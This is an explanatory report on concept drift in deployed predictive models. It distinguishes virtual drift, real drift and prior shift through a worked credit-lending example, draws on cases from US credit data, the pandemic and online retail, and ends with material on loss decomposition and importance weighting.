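# Concept drift in deployed predictive models: virtual drift, real drift and the loss of performance over time

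## What is concept drift, and how does virtual drift differ from real drift?

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a predictive model works on, and it has two main forms. In virtual drift, the mix of cases reaching the model changes, but cases of the same kind still have the same outcomes. In real drift, cases with the same recorded characteristics begin to have different outcomes. The problem arises wherever people fit a model to past data and then rely on it. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014) lists creditworthiness, demand prediction, customer profiling for marketing, spam filtering and medicine among the applications.

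### A model in use

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that uses what is known about a new case to estimate something not yet known. The model is deployed once an organisation uses it to make decisions. A standard example is the credit scorecard, which estimates the probability that a client will default. Lenders often use this estimate to decide whether to lend and how to price the loan (Allison, Budde and Visagie, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

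A predictive model uses the facts available at the time of prediction, called inputs and written X, to predict an outcome, written Y. For a loan, X might include the borrower's income, employment and payment history, and Y equals 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not. Developers build the model from past cases in which both X and Y are recorded, so that it can predict Y when only X is available.

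The true outcome, Y, is known only some time after the prediction, and this wait is called the label delay (in machine learning, a label is a recorded outcome). Hofer, Krempl and colleagues (2023) call it verification latency in *Models for Drift Adaptive Scoring*. If a lender defines default as missed payments within a year, the delay is a year. Some delay is unavoidable because, as Read and Žliobaitė (2022) point out in *Learning from Data Streams*, there would be no reason to predict outcomes that were already available.

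A hypothetical example illustrates the remaining terms. A lender's model predicts default risk from one input, whether an applicant is salaried or self-employed. In the training data, 80% of applicants are salaried, and 5% of them default. The other 20% are self-employed, and 15% of them default. The overall default rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07, or 7%. The model assigns each applicant their group's default rate, 5% for salaried applicants and 15% for self-employed ones.

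Loss measures how bad a prediction turned out to be. For probabilities, a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The 5% prediction of default then gives a loss of 0.0025 if the salaried applicant repays and 0.9025 if she defaults. The average loss over many applicants measures the model's error.

Average loss combines two qualities that matter separately, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The lender's model is calibrated if about 5% of the applicants with a 5% prediction default. Discrimination is how well the model ranks defaulters above repayers. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly drawn defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly drawn repayer, with ties counting half. Random ranking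 gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A model that predicted 7% for everyone would be calibrated on the training population but would not discriminate at all. A model that predicted 10% and 30% instead of 5% and 15% would rank applicants the same way but overstate every risk twofold.

### The two factors of the joint distribution

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome. The lender has only four combinations: salaried defaulters (4% of applicants), salaried repayers (76%), self-employed defaulters (3%) and self-employed repayers (17%). Gama and colleagues define concept drift between two times t₀ and t₁ as a difference in this distribution for at least some inputs:

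∃X : P_t₀(X, Y) ≠ P_t₁(X, Y)

These probabilities describe the process that generates the data, which nobody observes directly. A lender sees a finite batch of applicants, and the proportions in any two batches will differ a little by chance. For this reason, Read and Žliobaitė call detecting a change in P an inherently difficult and often subjective task.

The product rule of probability splits the joint distribution in two:

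P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of cases that arrive. The lender's model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Virtual drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift (a covariate is an input). Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes too.

In Case A, which is virtual drift, the lender's mix of salaried and self-employed applicants moves from 80/20 to 50/50, but their default rates stay at 5% and 15%. In Case B, which is real drift, the mix stays at 80/20 and the self-employed default rate stays at 15%, but the salaried rate rises from 5% to 10%. The overall default rate rises to 10% in A and 11% in B, so a manager who watched only that figure could hardly tell the two cases apart.

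Gama and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who reads property news online. While she is looking for a flat, articles on dwelling houses are relevant to her and articles on holiday homes are not. Virtual drift occurs if the portal gets a new editor and the style of the articles changes, but the same topics remain relevant. Real drift occurs if she buys a house and starts planning a holiday, because articles on holiday homes become relevant and those on dwelling houses no longer are, even though the articles themselves may not have changed.

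### Prior shift

The same joint distribution can also be written as P(Y) × P(X|Y), where P(Y) is the overall outcome rate, or prior, and P(X|Y) is the make-up of each outcome group, such as defaulters or repayers. *Handling the Risk of Obsolete Information* (Anagnostopoulos and Adams, 2017) applies this split to credit. A rise in the overall proportion of defaults is drift in the prior. If defaulters come to include more homeowners, that is drift in the class-conditional population, P(X|Y).

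Prior shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. It is tempting to set it beside virtual and real drift as a third, separate kind. Bayes' rule rules that out:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X), where P(X) = Σ P(X|y) × P(y), summed over the outcomes y

A change in P(Y) generally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), because P(Y) appears in the numerator of Bayes' rule and also in P(X). In the lender's training data, 57% of defaulters and 82% of repayers are salaried. Suppose those shares stay fixed while the overall default rate doubles from 7% to 14%. The salaried share of applicants then falls from 80% to about 78%, and the default rate rises to about 10% among the salaried and about 28% among the self-employed.

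Prior shift multiplies the odds of default by the same factor for every kind of applicant, about 2.16 in this example. It generally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), with two exceptions that don't apply to lending. If the inputs carry no information about the outcome, P(X) does not change. If they fully determine the outcome, P(Y|X) is 0 or 1 everywhere, so multiplying the odds has no effect on it.

| | Salaried share of applicants | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed | Overall default rate | Salaried share of defaulters |
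|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80% | 5% | 15% | 7% | 57% |
| Case A (virtual drift) | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Case B (real drift) | 80% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 73% |
| Prior shift | 78% | 10% | 28% | 14% | 57% |

P(Y) changes in every row below the first, but only the last row is a prior shift, because the make-up of the defaulters stays the same only there. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) states more generally that, across the two splits, a change in any one distribution forces a change in at least one other. Which component is said to have drifted therefore depends on the chosen split.

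### Where the terms come from

The phrase "concept drift" goes back to *Beyond incremental processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986), where "concept" had its older machine-learning sense of a category that a program learns from positive and negative examples. In their weather example, a low barometer reading sometimes means rain and sometimes doesn't, and for months after a volcanic eruption, formerly good signs of rain may become poor ones and poor signs may become useful. When a prediction fails, the learner therefore has to decide whether the failure is noise or the beginning of a change. They tested their program, STAGGER, by changing the definition of a category twice, from objects that were both red and squarish, to "small or circular", and then to "blue or green". Performance fell immediately after each change, and the program then learned the new definition. In present terms these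 were real drifts, because the same object changed category.

Widmer and Kubat introduced the distinction between real and virtual drift in 1993, in *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking*, but their definitions now look unfamiliar. Real drift meant a change in the world, such as in what people count as a fashionable skirt or a left-wing policy. Virtual drift meant an effect that arises only in the computer's model of the world. They attributed virtual drift mainly to training examples that arrive in a skewed order and to descriptions that leave out a relevant feature.

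Skewed examples fit the modern definition of virtual drift well enough, but the missing feature does not. Widmer and Kubat imagine a robot moving through a world where different laws hold in different places, and remark that nobody would grow a palm tree by the same methods in Africa and on the Arctic Circle. If the robot doesn't record its location, the same recorded inputs lead to different results after it moves. P(Y|X) has then changed, which is real drift by today's definition, even though the laws in each place have stayed the same. The 1993 distinction depended on the cause of the change, whereas the modern one depends only on which probabilities changed, given the recorded inputs. Hidden variables of this sort remained Widmer and Kubat's main interest. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) described algorithms that keep a window of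 recent, trusted examples and store old concept descriptions in case an earlier context returns.

Credit scoring has its own term, "population drift", which comes from Kelly, Hand and Adams (1999), in *The Impact of Changing Populations on Classifier Performance*. It refers to a difference between the population that supplied the design sample and the one that supplies future cases. Pavlidis, Tasoulis and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive consumer credit classification*, use it for changes that result from unexpected economic conditions and other factors. Hofer and colleagues list P(Y|X), P(X, Y), P(Y) and P(X) among the distributions it affects, so it is nearly a synonym for concept drift in the broad sense.

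These vocabularies had been diverging for years when Gama and colleagues tried to unify them in their 2014 survey. Their definition of real drift as a change in P(Y|X), with or without a change in P(X), has become the usual one. They were less successful with "virtual drift". They collected several incompatible meanings from earlier work, including a change in the data that shifts the decision boundary (the line between inputs that a classifier puts in different classes) and a change that leaves the target concept the same. They first describe virtual drift as a change in P(X) that does not affect P(Y|X), but a few lines later they describe it as any change in P(X).

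### Usage that still conflicts

Two definitions of virtual drift are still in use. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call any change in P(X) virtual drift, and note that some people call this "data drift" and use "concept drift" only for real drift. Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) define the terms the same way in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*. Under this definition, the same change can be both virtual and real. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, keep the condition that P(Y|X) stays unchanged in virtual drift, so a change cannot be both.

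Other authors define real drift more narrowly. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, use the term only when P(X) is fixed. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, call this case "actual drift" and treat a simultaneous change in P(X) and P(Y|X) as a third source of drift, which they say is common in practice. Lesort and colleagues also classify prior shift, which they call label shift, as a virtual drift that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. By Bayes' rule, that holds only in the exceptional case where the inputs determine the outcome. The classification makes some sense in continual learning, their setting, because new data often bring entirely new classes that do not overlap with the old ones. It fails for loans, because some applicants default while others with identical inputs repay.

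Read and Žliobaitė's definitions differ most from the others. They define real drift as a change in P(X|Y), rather than P(Y|X), and virtual drift as a change in P(X) while P(X|Y) stays the same. This affects how the lending cases are classified. In Case A, the salaried share of defaulters falls from 57% to 25%, so P(X|Y) has changed and the drift counts as real. A prior shift counts as virtual, even though it roughly doubles the default rate in each group.

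| Usage | Case A | Case B | Prior shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iovine and colleagues | virtual | real | real |
| Hinder and colleagues | virtual | real | both |
| Lesort and colleagues | virtual | real | virtual |
| Read and Žliobaitė | real | real | virtual |

The rest of this report uses the definitions in the first row. "Concept drift" is any change over time in P(X, Y). It is "virtual" if P(Y|X) stays the same and "real" if P(Y|X) changes, even if the mix of inputs changes too. Prior shift is therefore a particular form of real drift, outside the exceptional case. These definitions classify drift by what matters to someone with a fitted model, which is whether the relationship it estimates still holds.

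### Patterns over time

Either kind of drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. In abrupt drift, the distribution changes at a single point in time, as when an engineer replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. In gradual drift, cases come from both the old and the new distribution during the transition, with a growing share from the new one. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as happens in fashion.

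Many authors add incremental drift, in which the distribution itself passes through intermediate stages, as when a sensor slowly wears out and its readings shift. A one-off anomaly is not drift on any of these accounts, and Bayram and colleagues cite a proposed definition that excludes it by requiring the new distribution to last for more than one time step. Hinder and colleagues give seasons as an example of recurring drift, whereas Read and Žliobaitė reserve the word "drift" for changes that nobody could foresee and regard hot summers and cool winters as part of the concept.

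## What makes the inputs or the relationship change after deployment?

P(X) changes when a firm reaches or accepts different people, or records the same people differently. P(Y|X) changes when people with the same recorded characteristics begin to behave differently from earlier ones. Most documented cases in finance and marketing involve both changes.

### Changes in the inputs

A new acquisition channel brings in a different mix of customers. For example, more shoppers now reach online shops through links from AI chat services. Such visits to US retail sites were 393% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. retailers see surge in AI traffic*. Annual growth had slowed to 91% by Cyber Monday, the online sales event after Thanksgiving, but Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) puts the two-year increase at 1,373%. A purchase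 model fitted to 2024 data, with the referring site as an input, would have learned from relatively few of these visits. The drift would be purely virtual if the new visitors bought at the rate the model had learned for them, but their buying rate has changed too.

Lenders change their models' inputs when they change their lending criteria. Federal Reserve economists (2022) found that at the start of the pandemic, new US car loans to borrowers with the lowest credit scores fell sharply and stayed low, while lending to people with higher scores recovered. A lender that tightens along an input the model already uses, such as the score, changes P(X) among its borrowers but doesn't necessarily change P(Y|X). If loan officers also start rejecting people for reasons the model doesn't record, such as doubtful payslips, the accepted borrowers at every score become safer, so P(Y|X) changes too. The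 model can also have this effect when its predictions decide who gets a loan.

A customer base that gains few new members ages by almost a year every year, and inputs tied to age, such as length of credit history, change with it. This is virtual drift as long as the model records age and 50-year-olds behave as earlier 50-year-olds did. Changes in observed data are harder to classify as virtual or real. The New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) reports that the average age of US borrowers behind on their student loans rose from 38.6 in early 2020 to 40.4 in early 2025. This is a change in P(X|Y), the make-up of the delinquent group, and either an older pool of borrowers or worse repayment among older borrowers alone would produce it.

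An input field can also change its meaning while the people it describes stay the same. When the US government paused payments on federal student loans in 2020, it marked delinquent loans as current. Among borrowers who had been behind but not in default, the median credit score rose from 501 to 575 within a year, according to the New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025). A later programme, Fresh Start, did the same for loans in default. Payments resumed in late 2023, but missed federal payments were not reported to the credit bureaus for another year. By the end of that year, the New York Fed estimates, 15.6% of student-loan balances were more than 30 days late, above the pre-pandemic peak of 14.8%.

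When reporting of missed federal student loan payments resumed, the recorded rate of serious delinquency jumped from below 1% of balances to nearly 8% in the first quarter of 2025. The New York Fed found that more than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers saw their credit scores fall by over 100 points. A year later, just over 10% of balances were past due, according to the New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Much of the newly recorded delinquency had begun before reporting resumed. For a lender using the credit score as an input, P(X) changed abruptly in early 2025. P(Y|X) probably changed too, because a borrower with a score of 700 in 2024 could have had months of unreported arrears, which was much less likely by mid-2025.

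In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 to predict deaths in one US hospital, then tested every model on every year. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital switched to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes. The switch coincided with worse performance, even though the researchers had mapped both editions onto shared, broader categories. It may not have caused the decline, because other hospital practices may have changed around the same time. The anonymised dates can also place an admission in the wrong year.

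### Changes in the relationship

The economic cycle changes how likely a borrower with a given income and history is to fall behind. US delinquency on credit cards and car loans began to climb in late 2021 and had reached or passed its pre-pandemic level by early 2023. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) links the rise to fading government stimulus, laxer lending standards and larger car loans. Higher car prices and interest rates raised monthly car payments by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023, so a borrower in 2023 had higher payments than one with the same score three years earlier. Laxer standards also changed who was borrowing, which is a change in P(X). Both delinquency rates then levelled off, although the rate for car loans rose slightly again in the third quarter of 2025.

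A competitor's offer can change the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome without showing up in the firm's own inputs. Suppose a phone company uses customers' monthly bills and years with the company to predict who will leave. When a rival halves its prices, customers with the same bill and history start to leave more often. In lending, a cheaper rival tends to attract the applicants who qualify for its offer, who are often the safer ones. Those who still apply to the original lender then default more often at each recorded level of income.

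Customer habits changed quickly in AI-referred shopping. The conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, went from well below that of other traffic to well above it. The table combines the two Adobe releases with figures for August 2025 and September 2026 that von Hoffman (2026) reports from Adobe's data in *AI traffic drives 83% more revenue per visit*.

| Date | Conversion of AI-referred visits, relative to other visits |
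|---|---|
| March 2025 | 38% worse |
| August 2025 | 9% worse |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% better |
| March 2026 | 42% better |
| September 2026 | 90% better |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% better |

Adobe attributes part of the reversal to growing trust, since 66% of the people it surveyed believed that AI tools gave accurate results. A model trained in early 2025 to predict that these visitors were less likely to buy would have been wrong about them within a year. The figures are relative, so a fall in conversion among other visitors would also raise them. Adobe also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software to retailers who want this traffic. Still, the March and Cyber Monday comparisons both show a change in the same direction, and neither depends on the season.

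Fraudsters change the relationship on purpose. Suppose 100 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent. Of the fraudulent payments, 80 are large and 20 are small; of the honest ones, 900 are large and 9,000 are small. A large payment then has an 8.2% chance of being fraudulent (80 of 980) and a small one 0.2%. Once the bank starts to block large payments, the fraudsters switch to 20 large payments and 80 small ones. The chance of fraud falls to 2.2% for a large payment and rises to 0.9% for a small one. Because fraud is rare, even a complete change of tactics can leave P(X) almost the same. Here, the share of payments that are large falls only from 9.8% to 9.2%.

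### When an unrecorded variable moves

Several of these cases share a mechanism. Let Z be something that affects the outcome but that the model does not record. The relationship the model sees is then an average over the values of Z:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, Z) × P(Z|X), summed over the values of Z

A change in P(Z|X), the mix of hidden types among people with the same recorded inputs, can therefore change P(Y|X) even if P(Y|X, Z) stays the same.

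In the invented lending example, the default rate among salaried applicants rose from 5% to 10% in Case B, while the share of salaried applicants stayed at 80%. Suppose that Z is job security, that salaried people in secure jobs default at 3%, and that those in insecure jobs default at 23%. At first 10% of salaried applicants have insecure jobs, and their overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%. A downturn raises the insecure share to 35%, and the rate becomes 0.65 × 3% + 0.35 × 23% = 10%. To the lender, this is real drift. A second lender that asks about job security would see the same applicants like this:

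| Applicants | Default rate, before and after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, secure job | 3% | 72% | 52% |
| Salaried, insecure job | 23% | 8% | 28% |
| Self-employed | 15% | 20% | 20% |

None of the default rates has changed, so the drift is virtual for the second lender. The same downturn can therefore count as real or virtual drift, depending on which inputs a model has. Widmer and Kubat's robot, which did not record its location, is another example.

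The reverse can also happen. If the default rate fell to 2% in secure jobs and rose to 32% in insecure ones, with 10% of salaried applicants still in insecure jobs, the overall salaried rate would stay at 5%. Only the second lender would face real drift.

A car lender that recorded each borrower's monthly payment relative to income would probably have classed part of the rise in delinquency after 2021 as virtual drift. In online shopping, a hidden variable may be how close a visitor already is to buying. Von Hoffman calls it a reasonable inference that some AI-referred shoppers had done more research before they clicked, though Adobe's data cannot show what happened before the click.

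An experiment that compared places rather than dates supports the mechanism more directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained a model on census records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7% there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and they attributed 89% of the drop to a difference in P(Y|X). When they added an input on English-language ability, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. They conjecture that such differences are common in tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a lender's) because variables are missing. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, state this explanation as fact and contrast tabular data with images, which people label consistently.

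However, adding inputs does not always help. A modeller could turn all drift into virtual drift by adding the date as an input, because the relationship on any given date is fixed by definition. But the training data contain no examples from future dates, so the model would have learned nothing about them.

### Faults that look like drift

A data pipeline is the software that collects, converts and delivers the values a model uses. When it breaks, the recorded data change even though customers and their behaviour have not. In the lending example, such a fault can look like either virtual or real drift.

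Suppose an update to the application form wrongly records 30 of every 80 salaried applicants as self-employed. The recorded mix moves from 80/20 to 50/50, as in Case A, so anyone monitoring only the inputs would diagnose virtual drift. The difference from Case A appears when the outcomes arrive. The group recorded as self-employed now consists of 30 salaried people who default at 5% and 20 self-employed people who default at 15%, so its default rate is 9% rather than 15%. The overall default rate is still 7%, whereas in Case A it rose to 10%.

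A fault in the outcome field can look like Case B. If the payments system logs one in 19 salaried repayers as a defaulter, the recorded default rate among salaried applicants doubles from 5% to 10%, while the inputs still look normal.

Unity, which makes video game development software and also sells advertising, had faults of this sort in early 2022. GamesIndustry.biz's *Unity revenues up modestly as losses mount in Q2* reports that Unity's ad-targeting tool, Audience Pinpointer, became less accurate and some of its training data lost their value, partly because the company had taken in bad data from a large customer. Unity put the cost at about $110 million for the year. It had relied heavily on the tool since Apple began requiring apps to ask users' permission before tracking them for advertisers. Because that rule did change what advertisers could record, it would have been easy to blame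 the market for a fault in the company's own systems.

Data faults and permanent changes need different remedies. If engineers repair a broken field, the old model works again, whereas a model refitted to the faulty records would learn the fault. After a permanent change, such as a hospital's adoption of new diagnosis codes, engineers have to adapt the model. They can often recognize a fault because it starts on the day of a software release or affects only one branch or one version of an app. Comparing a sample of stored values with the original documents is a more reliable check.

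### The pandemic of 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic changed the inputs, the relationship and the records within months. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed banks about their use of machine learning, and around 35% reported that the pandemic had made their models perform worse. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) suggest that the likely reasons were rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers pause payments). They conclude that the crisis caused both "data drift" and "concept drift", which roughly correspond to virtual and real drift.

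The survey covered 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), so 35% is about nine banks. They reported whether the effect was small or large, and nobody measured virtual and real drift separately. The survey took place five months into the crisis, when lenders could not yet check one-year default predictions against a full year of pandemic outcomes, and payment holidays were keeping arrears out of the records.

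In the US, relief programmes helped raise many people's credit scores, and the share of borrowers with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about 23% to 18%, which changed P(X). At the same time, delinquency fell to near-record lows at every level of the score, so P(Y|X) changed too. Among borrowers in the bottom quarter of scores, delinquency fell most on mortgages and student loans, for which forbearance was mandatory (Federal Reserve, 2021). Some of the improvement therefore came from how lenders recorded missed payments.

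Homeowners who paused their mortgage payments saw their credit scores rise 14 points on average, twice the gain of borrowers who did not, because their credit reports counted the paused payments as made. Researchers at the New York Fed warned that the score might therefore lose some of its power to signal creditworthiness, in a post covered by Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021).

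The delinquency rate on subprime car loans rose from about 12% before the pandemic to 15.2% by the third quarter of 2023. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) recalculated the 2023 rates using each borrower's credit score from late 2019.

| Score group | Delinquency rate, actual scores | Delinquency rate, 2019 scores | Share of balances, actual scores | Share of balances, 2019 scores |
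|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 15.2% | 10.4% | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Near prime | 2.6% | 2.5% | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Prime | 0.3% | 0.4% | 54.6% | 44.4% |
| All car loans | 3.5% | 3.5% | 100% | 100% |

Both calculations use the same borrowers and missed payments, and differ only in how they sort the borrowers. Many people had moved up out of the subprime group, and those who remained were riskier on average. The hidden variable is a borrower's underlying ability to pay, and its distribution among people with subprime scores had changed.

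The recalculation probably overstates this effect. A score from 2019 was almost four years old by then and did not reflect later troubles that would have moved a borrower into the subprime group. Old scores would separate good borrowers from bad less accurately even without a pandemic. Driscoll and colleagues do not present 10.4% as the true rate. As further evidence that does not rely on old scores, they show that delinquency rose most in the score bands whose loan balances had shrunk most.

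## Why does drift make predictions worse, and when does it do no harm?

Drift can raise a model's average loss by making the outcomes harder to predict for any model with the same inputs, or by making this model's predictions wrong. Updating the model helps only in the second case.

### Reducible and irreducible loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Suppose a model predicts a default probability of p for a group of applicants whose true default rate is q. A share q of them default, each with a loss of (1 − p)², and the rest repay, each with a loss of p². The group's expected loss is therefore

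q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible loss. It does not depend on the prediction, so it remains even if the model predicts the exact default rate. The term (p − q)² is the reducible loss, which a better model with the same inputs would remove. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) shows, with a lemma adapted from Kull and Flach, that a similar split holds for every proper scoring rule (a loss that is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability).

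In the invented lending example, the irreducible loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for a salaried applicant and 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 for a self-employed one. With the original 80/20 mix, the average is 0.0635. The table shows the same calculation for each kind of drift, with the model unchanged.

| | Brier score | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.0635 | 0.0635 | 0 |
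| Case A (virtual drift) | 0.0875 | 0.0875 | 0 |
| Case B (real drift) | 0.0995 | 0.0975 | 0.0020 |
| Prior shift | 0.1208 | 0.1152 | 0.0056 |

In Case A, the score gets 38% worse although the model is still exactly right. The lender now has more self-employed applicants, who are harder to predict because a default rate of 15% leaves more doubt about each person than one of 5%. In Case B, the model is wrong about salaried applicants, but correcting it would only lower the score from 0.0995 to 0.0975, leaving about 94% of the deterioration.

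A change in score therefore doesn't prove whether a model is right or wrong. If the default rate among salaried applicants fell from 5% to 1%, the Brier score would improve to 0.0347, even though the model would overstate their risk fivefold.

Once the outcomes are known, the lender can compare the actual Brier score with the score expected if the predictions are right, which is the average of p(1 − p) over current applicants. In Case A the expected score is 0.0875, which matches the actual score. In Case B it is 0.0635, far below the actual 0.0995. A large gap shows that the predictions are wrong, but a match is not conclusive, because errors in different groups can cancel out.

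A small reducible loss can still matter. In Case B it is only 0.0020, because squaring shrinks small differences between probabilities, but among 1,000 applicants the model predicts 40 salaried defaulters when the lender should expect 80.

### How virtual drift can make a model worse

Case A did no lasting damage because the model had the exact default rate for each group. Most models only approximate the true relationship. If no choice of parameters would reproduce P(Y|X), the model is misspecified, and its best approximation depends on which inputs are common.

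Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with no noise, and an analyst fits a straight line to data in which x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line with the lowest mean squared error is y = x − 1/6, and its error is 1/180, or about 0.0056. The inputs then move to the range from 1 to 2, while y = x² still holds. This is purely virtual drift, but the old line's error on the new range is about 1.34, 241 times as large. At x = 2, the line predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4.

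Refitting the line to data from the new range gives y = 3x − 13/6, and the error is 1/180 again. A straight line fits the curve equally well on both ranges, but each range needs a different line. A quadratic curve fitted to the original data would have had no error on either range.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) splits the error on a new population into three parts. Noise is the part that no model can remove. Approximation error is the remaining error of the best model of the chosen type, here the best straight line for the new population. Estimation error is the distance between the fitted model and that best one. For the old line on the new range, noise is zero, approximation error is 1/180, and estimation error is 4/3.

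Even a correctly specified model can have a large estimation error where it had little training data. Suppose the lender had trained its model on 1,000 loans, of which 20 went to self-employed borrowers. The default rate in a sample of 20 typically differs from the true 15% by about 8 percentage points, which adds an expected 0.0064 to the loss on each self-employed applicant. While these applicants make up 2% of the total, the error adds only about 0.0001 to the overall Brier score. If virtual drift raises their share to 50%, the same error adds 0.0032, more than the whole reducible loss in Case B.

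Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two ways a change in inputs raises loss. The new population may contain more cases that are familiar but hard to predict, or more cases that were rare or absent in training. They suggest giving the relevant training examples more weight for familiar cases and collecting new data for unfamiliar ones. Reweighting would not help in Case A, however, because although the extra self-employed applicants are familiar and hard to predict, the model already predicts their default rate correctly.

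### Importance weighting

Importance weighting lets an analyst refit a model to old data as if the data came from the new population. Each training case counts in proportion to how much more common its inputs have become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

In Case A the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a salaried applicant and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a self-employed one, so the 80/20 training sample counts as a 50/50 sample. As long as P(Y|X) has not changed, the weighted average loss on the old population equals the ordinary average loss on the new one:

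E_new[loss] = E_old[w(X) × loss]

The method needs outcomes only for the old cases, so a lender can estimate the weights from recent applications without waiting to see who defaults. If only P(Y|X) changes, as in Case B, every weight equals 1 and the method has no effect.

The basic theory comes from Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He showed that in large samples the best weight for a misspecified model is the ratio w(x). For a correctly specified model, it is best to use no weights. In moderate-sized samples, the best choice lies between these extremes.

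Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, illustrate the misspecified case with a linear model of a quadratic relationship, like the straight line above. Fitting the model without weights gives a line that suits the training inputs, while adding weights gives one that suits the new inputs.

Weighting works only if every kind of case that can occur in the new population had some chance of appearing in the old one. In the straight-line example, no training point lies above 1, so the formula divides by zero there and the analyst has nothing to weight. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, describe an infinite ratio as "not fixable in general".

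If a tenth of the training points had instead been spread evenly between 1 and 2, an unweighted line would have an error of about 0.29 on that range. Weighting would reduce the error to 1/180, given enough data, but only by ignoring the other nine-tenths of the points.

Weighting causes this loss of information. If 1% of a lender's training loans went to self-employed borrowers and they now make up half of its applicants, each of those loans gets a weight of 50. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², 1,000 weighted loans carry about as much information as 40 unweighted ones. The problem can be much worse when inputs are continuous. If the training inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and the new ones with variance above 2, the variance of the weights is infinite. One training case is likely to receive a very large weight and the others almost none, according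 to *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018). *Stratified Learning* (2021) points out that the variance can also rise sharply with the number of inputs, which is a serious drawback for models with dozens of inputs.

An analyst can limit the variance by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the lender's weights of 0.625 and 2.5 become about 0.79 and 1.58. Zhang and colleagues combined models fitted with different values of λ and tested the combination on US birth records. They fitted linear models of birth weight to small samples from 2016 and predicted birth weights in 2024. In each of 1,000 trials, they measured how much each method's mean squared error exceeded that of the best method in the trial, in squared kilograms.

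| Births in the training sample | No weights | Full weights | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0112 | 0.0142 | 0.0103 |
| 100 | 0.0026 | 0.0035 | 0.0022 |
| 150 | 0.0011 | 0.0018 | 0.0008 |
| 200 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, although the gap had almost closed at 200 births. A bank or a large retailer would have far more data, so variance would matter less and misspecification more. In the simulations, too, unweighted models did best when data were scarce and noisy, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell. The birth records are also an imperfect test of the theory, because the relationship between birth weight and the inputs may have changed over the eight years.

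### Newer results on well-specified models

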